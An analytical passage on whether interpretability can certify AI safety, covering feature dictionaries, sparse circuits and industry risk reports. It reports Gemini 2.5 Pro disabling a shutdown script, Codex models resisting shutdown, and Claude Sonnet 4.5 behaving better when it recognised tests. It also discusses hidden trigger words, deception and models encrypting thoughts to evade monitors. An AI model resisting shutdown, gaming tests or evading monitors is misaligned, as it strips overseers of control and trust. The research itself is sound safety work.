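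However, the guarantees concern average accuracy. The second strategy confirms the model's answers on about 95% of the inputs and counts the rest as failures. The proof therefore gives no assurance about roughly 790,000 inputs, although the model gets nearly all of them right. An auditor looking for one bad input would still have to search those.

Much of the lost accuracy comes from adding up worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a model contributes 2 to the correct answer when the largest number is odd and 8 when it is even, while another part contributes 9 when it is odd and 3 when it is even. The total is always 11. A proof that bounds each part separately can only add the minimums, 2 and 3, and so guarantees only 5. Gross and colleagues recovered some of this loss by moving predictable variation from one part to another. Without this step, their guaranteed accuracy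 fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

Small unexplained errors cause the same problem. The table that determines the models' attention has one dominant pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next, so a summary that keeps only this pattern is very accurate. But the table is a product of several smaller tables. When the researchers simplified each of those instead, they had to assume the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, so the limit they could prove on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. This made the accuracy guarantee useless.

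The effect grows with the number of parts. In the earlier example, 51 leaks of 0.01 were enough to make the model state a falsehood if they all had the same sign. With random signs, 100 such leaks would typically add up to about 0.1, well within the limit of 0.5. To rule out the worst case, an auditor has to know why the errors largely cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases, which could still be useful but would not cover every case, as the certificate was supposed to.

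### Whether auditors can ignore the small scale

Dmitry Vaintrob, replying to Segerie in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, grants that listing and understanding everything in a model is probably too hard and too expensive, but he doesn't think it is necessary. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand by analysing its beams, without knowing how the atoms in the steel are arranged. Small-scale details affect large-scale behaviour only through a few quantities that engineers understand, such as heat and strain. Physicists call this separation of scales.

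Vaintrob suggests that neural networks may have the same property. Circuits that associate names or repeat earlier text would be small-scale, and representations of a chess position or a complicated sentence would be larger-scale. Deception would also be a large-scale behaviour. If only a few such behaviours are active on each token, auditors could check all of them for signs of deception using few resources. This would monitor the model as it runs, rather than certify it before release.

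Vaintrob offers this as a plausible story and doesn't claim that it is more than 50% likely. He also accepts that a network's weights could in theory contain deception that no inspection can distinguish from harmless randomness, though he doubts that training produces such networks.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, which Vaintrob co-wrote, sets out a research programme for turning the idea into a guarantee. It borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that makes the same large-scale predictions. Applied to a network, the procedure would work roughly as follows:

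1. Choose a behaviour to predict and an acceptable error.
2. Merge fine-grained features into coarser ones. For example, entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer might become a single entry for scientists.
3. Prove that whatever the coarse description leaves out can't change the behaviour by more than the acceptable error.

The bare list of features lacks the third step, which would put a limit on the unexplained part. Nobody has carried out this step for a realistic network. The researchers expect to prove separation of scales first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they don't yet know which way of merging features suits a neural network. They would prefer a strict guarantee, but the one they consider achievable is probabilistic.

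Separation of scales can fail in physical systems, too. A tiny crack can bring down a bridge, and an engineer who looked only at the beams would miss it. Auditors who looked only at a coarse description of a model would similarly miss a code word that triggers hidden behaviour. To rely on that description, they would first have to show that the model contains no small details like this, which would require searching at the small scale.

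Some researchers also object to listing features because they expect capable models to rely on general methods that apply to many problems, and a list of features records mainly the results of those methods. The list for a model that can add any two numbers below 100 might have thousands of entries for particular sums, but an auditor needs to understand the procedure for adding. On this view, a dictionary is best used as a source of clues: researchers would find a family of related features and then look in the weights for the structure that produces them.

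Like Vaintrob's, this view holds that the important facts are on a larger scale than single features. But it also raises a difficulty for his proposed check, which assumes that deception is a behaviour auditors can recognise when it is active. If a model deceives by combining general methods in a way new to it, as in the story about the laboratory, there may be no such behaviour to find until the model produces it.

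## How proponents qualified the argument after 2023

By the end of 2024 every premise had been challenged, and the researchers who had hoped for a complete inventory responded in different ways. Some changed their minds, while others repeated a caution they had expressed from the start. The papers of 2022 and 2023 had called the idea speculative, so a researcher who wrote in 2025 that no inventory was in sight had not necessarily changed position.

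### Olah's five hurdles

In "The Next Five Hurdles", a July 2024 note among the informal updates from Anthropic's interpretability team, Olah named five problems that stood between researchers and a mechanistic understanding of networks. A year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, but he thought researchers had since made enough progress on it to ask what else stood in the way. Each of the five also bears on a premise of the safety argument, though Olah was not writing about certifying networks.

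| Hurdle | What the problem is | Premise it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Dictionaries extract only part of what a model represents | 2, that researchers can know the list is complete |
| Cross-layer superposition | A feature may be spread over several layers | 1, that the model consists of units researchers can list |
| Attention superposition | Attention heads may share jobs, so that no single head does any one of them | 1 |
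| Interference weights | Many connections between features are by-products of superposition | 4, that facts about the parts settle what the whole does |
| Zooming out | An account of millions of small parts is not yet an account of the model | 4 |

Under cross-layer superposition, neurons in layers 10, 11 and 12 might each compute a third of a feature. A separate dictionary for each layer would then list only a faint entry, and an auditor could approve all three entries without noticing that they were one mechanism. Crosscoders are meant to solve this by building one dictionary for several layers.

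Olah was fairly optimistic. Few people had worked on these problems, so he thought early progress might be easy. Superposition had blocked most of the work that came after it, whereas researchers could work on the new problems in parallel. He added that after solving all five, researchers would still face the final challenge of understanding the network. None of the five concerns how an auditor would judge whether an entry is harmful, so a team that solved them all would still have to defend the third premise.

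The note retracted little, because Olah had already called enumeration highly speculative in 2023. His remark about dark matter in the same set of updates was a larger qualification, because the argument's second premise is false as stated if the rarest features are impossible to find.

### A scan that finds most problems

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a more modest aim in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that the company's long-run aspiration was a "brain scan" with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that users could exploit to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

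A claim qualified by "high probability" or "most" is no longer universal. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious hidden fault and the scan catches 95% of these faults without false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty and 5 of them pass, along with the 900 sound ones. The chance that a model with a clean scan is faulty is 5 in 905, or about 0.6%. That would be a huge improvement on 10%, but it would not justify an auditor signing a statement about every possible input. The auditor would also need to know the scan's detection rate, which can only be measured on faults that somebody has planted or already found.

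Unlike a certificate of safety, a scan for problems is useful before it is finished. Amodei wrote that interpretability is not "an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. An inventory that lists 99% of a model's features can't rule out a dangerous one, but it could be a very good scan. This matters because Amodei didn't expect a complete inventory soon. He wrote that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of a model's features and only a small number of its circuits, which he expected to run into the millions.

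He compared the procedure to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see whether the treatment is working. The comparison is imperfect because training might teach a model to hide its faults from the scan, which a tumour can't learn to do. Using the scan to guide retraining could therefore make the scan less reliable. If retraining removes a fault 80% of the time and otherwise only makes it invisible to the scan, one in five models with a clean second scan would still be faulty.

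Amodei's hopes remained absolute in one respect. He thought that people who could look inside models might be able to "systematically block all jailbreaks", the tricks users use to get a model to ignore its safety training. This claim covers all inputs and concerns misuse, where the inventory argument is weakest.

Amodei settled for a scan partly because he thought time might be short. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. His essay is hard to count as a retraction, because Anthropic's researchers had never promised a certificate and he was describing what they might have ready in time.

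### Google DeepMind tests its dictionaries

The change was sharper at Google DeepMind, and it began with an experiment. Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful for any task that could be measured without reference to interpretability. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results of using sparse autoencoders to recognise harmful requests. Lewis Smith, the first author, had already questioned whether features make up the whole of a network's computation.

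The researchers used the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They collected 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some not, and trained two kinds of detector on them. One was an ordinary linear probe, which could use the whole activation, and the other could use only a few entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They then tested both on 3,850 prompts with tricks that the training prompts had not contained. Some were harmful requests disguised as role-play. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

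Proponents expected a probe to do better on familiar prompts and a detector built from a few meaningful dictionary entries to do better on new ones. A probe can learn accidental patterns in its training prompts, which the detector should ignore.

Instead, the probe generalised better than the detectors built from dictionary entries. Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds. Detectors that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training prompts. Detectors that used about 20 entries could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new kinds. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

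The researchers also ran a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation, instead of the activation itself, and measured how much the probe's score fell.

| Dictionary | Fall on training prompts | Fall on similar prompts | Fall on new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was tiny on familiar prompts and 20 to 50 times larger on unfamiliar ones. The dictionary had therefore failed to reproduce some of the information in the activation that identifies harmful intent, and a test on familiar prompts would barely have shown this.

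Smith and colleagues gave several possible explanations, each a problem for a different premise. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's basic concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would have no short description of it. The dictionary may have learned the right concepts only in a blurred form, which would make its entries hard to judge. Or it may lack the necessary directions. The researchers guessed that a mixture of these was responsible.

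This result was a problem for anyone who wanted to audit a model by reading a list of its features. "The user wants to do harm" is the kind of concept an auditor would search for. A simple probe could detect it almost perfectly from the model's activations, yet no single entry in the dictionary captured it. An auditor who found no matching label and concluded that the model doesn't distinguish harmful requests would have been wrong.

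But the test also favoured the probe, which needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. The case for an inventory was always strongest for problems nobody has thought of, which have no labelled examples. The dictionary did rather well at exposing one such problem. One of its best features for telling harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers might not have noticed this flaw in their data without the dictionary. Fixing it also helped the probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could reveal such flaws as well.

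Smith and colleagues also pointed out that the usual measure of a dictionary's readability can be misleadingly high, because it averages over entries and ignores how often each is active. Suppose 990 of a dictionary's 1,000 entries are readable and each is active on one token in 10,000, while the other 10 are unreadable and each is active on a fifth of all tokens. The dictionary is 99% readable by the usual measure. But on average, about two unreadable entries and only 0.1 readable ones are active on each token, so an auditor could not interpret 95% of the activity.

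The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They wrote that it was "clear now" that these tools in their current form were far from finding a true set of concepts inside a model, and that it was unclear whether such a set exists. The argument's first premise is that it does. The team still thought dictionaries useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and did not claim that the premise is false, but they stopped basing their plans on it.

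### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Nanda's team went further and gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They explained the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In response to the anticipated objection that they were just giving up, they agreed that in a strictly technical sense they were.

Their reasons go beyond dictionaries:

- Reconstruction error shows no signs of going away. Larger dictionaries keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones had left out, so the error isn't just noise.
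- Networks repair themselves. When researchers switch off one part, others often make up for it, so the experiment may suggest that an important part does nothing.
- A modern model writes long chains of reasoning, uses tools and takes part in long exchanges, with an element of chance at every step. The computation to be explained is far larger than a single pass through the network.
- Models designed to be readable show no signs of becoming cheap enough to compete with the leading ones.

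The team broadly sees a network as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main aspects of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They were content to ignore the tail or put a limit on its effects. This seems sensible for most purposes, but the tail is the main obstacle to certifying that a model has no dangerous behaviour, because a response to a rare code word would be in it.

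Some proponents proposed choosing a concrete goal that matters for safety instead of aiming for complete understanding. They suggested finding a task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal and trying the simplest methods first. Their main example came from Anthropic, whose usual tests had found misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic researchers weakened its awareness of being tested by taking the difference between its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts and subtracting it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%.

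An inventory was supposed to make it possible, among other things, to detect that a model behaves better during tests. Here researchers did this with a single direction and a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better. However, the direction they subtracted might have included something connected with misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the 8% instead of uncovering it. Nanda's team doubted this but listed it as something to check.

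In another study, the team abandoned its earlier view that methods which look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a simulated computer that would shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

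That study shows both the strength and the limits of testing. "Always complied" describes only the runs the researchers tried on one model. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

In July 2025 Neel Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he now thought interpretability had a high chance of being a medium-sized success, whereas he had once seen a low chance of an enormous one. The idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", he said in remarks quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, and he did not think researchers could realistically give the robust guarantees that some people want. He hoped that detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would be enough if other safety methods filled the gaps.

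The value of an incomplete inventory depends on which concepts it misses. If the misses are random, a plan that the model represents a hundred times is almost certain to show up. But if the same 10% of concepts is always missing and the plan depends on one of them, it will never show up, however often the model represents it. Earlier evidence that dictionaries systematically miss rare concepts suggests that both kinds of miss will occur.

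This was a change of aim for Nanda's team, who said the goal of reverse-engineering had guided their work. They had always considered it a long shot, but they did not claim to have shown that it can't succeed. They called it one bet among several and argued that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good elsewhere. In a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda described the old hope as reverse-engineering a model fully "so we can say for sure there's no deception there", and called it narrow.

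### Researchers who had never needed the whole list

Samuel Marks, who worked on Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, reacted differently to the disappointing results. He accepted that people who saw sparse autoencoders as a step towards enumerative safety had good reason to revise their views, but he had not been one of them. He had thought for some time that exhaustive, highly accurate understanding might be little more useful than vague understanding, and that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a rough version should be useful already.

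He also disagreed about which uses of interpretability are most valuable. He put only about 35% of its expected value in finding problems that nobody had anticipated, which was one of the two main attractions of the 2022 argument. He expected more from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might tell users what it believes to be true, or what it expects them to believe. Both rules give the same answer whenever users are right. If people can't supply examples where the answers differ, they can't train the wrong rule away, but they might be able to find it inside the model and remove it.

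Marks and his colleagues had tried something like this on a program that guesses people's professions from short biographies. Gender and profession were correlated in the training data, so the program learned to rely on gender. The researchers read the features it used, judged which ones concerned gender and removed them, without any data that separated gender from profession. Marks conceded that simply deleting certain words also works well on this task, so the task was easier than he had expected and the result was weaker evidence for his team's method. Other researchers doubted that developers would often lack data separating two correlated traits, because they can usually create it with enough effort.

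If Marks is right, the second premise and the certificate both matter much less than the argument's proponents supposed. Removing a known bad mechanism improves a model, but it doesn't show that the model has no others.

Segerie, by contrast, became more optimistic. His 2023 essay had treated enumeration as hopeless, but more than a year later he wrote that the success of sparse autoencoders had surprised him. He said he had perhaps been wrong about whether features could be enumerated, and that enumerative safety could be an endgame for interpretability after all. He had known people who tried the same idea earlier and failed, and he thought he had underestimated how much computing power would help.

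He gave up only his confidence that researchers could never extract features from a large model in bulk. He kept his objections about completeness and about judging the features they extract. He still found it very unclear how anyone would build a safety argument from sparse autoencoders, and he repeated that a dictionary won't reveal deception if its training text never contains the trigger. He thought the strong feature hypothesis was probably false. He also noted that language models predict text better than people do, so some of their features may be beyond human understanding.

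### The defence of complete understanding

OpenAI's interpretability researchers still aimed for full understanding, but by changing the models. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the approach "a very ambitious bet". In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several jobs. The researchers trained small language models with the great majority of weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few dozen others. This approach develops the first route that Elhage and colleagues considered in 2022, building models without superposition.

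They then gave the models simple tasks and removed everything that wasn't needed. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python, where a quotation that opens with a single mark must end with a single mark and one that opens with a double mark must end with a double. The circuit they found does this in four steps:

1. It records single and double quotation marks in separate channels.
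2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these channels into one signal that means "there is a quotation mark" and another that means "it is this type".
3. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. This was a complete explanation of one behaviour, which almost nobody had achieved in a language model before. The researchers could only partly explain more complicated behaviours, such as tracking a variable's type.

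For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Making the model larger improves both, but only up to a point. The paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls it a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable. A model with a trillion weights has about 20,000 times as many as one with 50 million. OpenAI suggested extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models to get around this limit.

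A few days after Nanda's announcement, Leo Gao, one of the researchers and the first author of the earlier paper on GPT-4's dictionary, defended the aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that full understanding helps most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they would for an honest model and a scheming one. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working, which matters because future systems will probably differ a lot from present ones.

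Gao replied to the charge that the goal is too vague to measure by saying that the field has demanding tests and is nowhere near passing them. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest ones, and progress means passing gradually stricter versions. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour in GPT-2 contained over two dozen whole attention heads. The new circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and the researchers test them by replacing everything else with its average over all training text. Gao granted that the comparison isn't quite fair, since his team trained new models to be readable.

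He also admitted that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are generally much less readable than those in the circuits his team had isolated. This matters for enumeration because an auditor has to read every part. Most work on circuits examines what a part does in one task, although the same part may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used an automated system based on language models to test whether individual weights can be understood across all the training text, and concluded that they appear to be interpretable. This is close to what enumerative safety requires, but the models were small and had been built to be interpretable.

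Researchers who split up a network's weights, such as Bushnaq and colleagues, also kept the ambitious aim, and Gao called their approach a promising alternative. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research, kept the aim too. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box and expresses confidence that researchers can build the tools to make the most advanced systems understandable.

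A commenter on Gao's post challenged the second premise, arguing that nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even if a person only had to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time, being certain of the answer would still require showing that "there's no hidden structure anywhere in the AI" that invalidates it, which again requires all the detail. If a decent but uncertain argument is enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious.

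Another commenter thought that ambitious methods could still go further than pragmatic ones. Many safety methods find a warning sign and then in some way select for models that don't show it, which encourages models to hide the sign. Someone who understands the cause of a problem can correct the cause, and might be harder to fool. A third commenter pointed out that, in the worst case, an AI could encrypt its thoughts so that a monitor couldn't read them.

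The pragmatic turn also drew broader criticism. In a comment on the team's announcement, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton trying to predict the effects of mechanics before he had invented it. He wanted more research where, if it works, people will know beforehand that it has. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes from small steps. He wrote that much of his colleagues' work could make the difference between catastrophe and no catastrophe, though not necessarily in a way anyone could know in advance.

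The distinctive value of enumerative safety was that an auditor could sign a claim about all of a model's features before release. Shah may well be right that other methods would reduce the risk by as much, but developers who rely on them will find out only after release whether he is.

The pragmatic approach also has a tension between improving scores and understanding the model, since either can happen without the other. If scores decide which projects continue, researchers will tend to drop work that only adds understanding, and an inventory would need a lot of that work.

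### What safety reports rely on

Anthropic now publishes its reasoning for judging its models safe enough, so anyone can check what part an inventory of features plays in it. The first such document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

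Interpretability plays a small part in Anthropic's reports from early 2026. To support the claim that a model could not have undermined the company's assessment of it, Anthropic lists considerations including the model's unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to sabotage work, and exercises with models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. The list mentions "exploratory interpretability investigations" near the end.

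In these targeted searches, researchers start from a suspicion, such as that a model knows when it's being tested, and look for internal evidence of it. They can find things that no other method shows. In earlier internal versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic's analysis of activations revealed reasoning about concealment and manipulation that did not appear in the model's written reasoning. This was valuable evidence that something was present, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that nothing is there.

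The most detailed case so far is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims. In the report, "pervasive" misalignment is roughly the sort that affects a model's behaviour in general, and "context-dependent" misalignment is the sort that appears only in some situations.

| Claim | How strongly Anthropic puts it |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
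| Known misalignment will cause harm | Low expected harm |
| Models have severe pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about | Very unlikely |
| Severe context-dependent misalignment that nobody knows about will cause harm | Low expected harm |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Mostly likely |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
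| The company has considered the relevant threats | Sufficiently |
| Somebody has deliberately engineered misalignment into a model | Low risk |

These are estimates that can be combined, not claims that a mechanism is absent. If there were a 2% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and a 40% chance that safeguards would fail against it, the chance of both would be 0.8%, and a mistake about one estimate would not invalidate the whole case. This is a reasonable way to manage risk without a complete inventory of features, and engineers treat many other dangerous systems the same way.

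For the third claim, that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, the company relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that there may be context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The code word that makes a model sabotage its work is an extreme case of such misalignment, and finding cases like it was a main purpose of inspecting the full inventory of features.

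*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, points out that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in its previous report to "low". A month later Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argued that the whole field lacked a settled way of measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests.

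The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

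Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

A safety argument based on a model's limited ability weakens as models become more capable. A disconnection certificate would avoid this problem because it depends only on what feeds into a dangerous circuit, but auditors would have to establish it again for each new set of weights.
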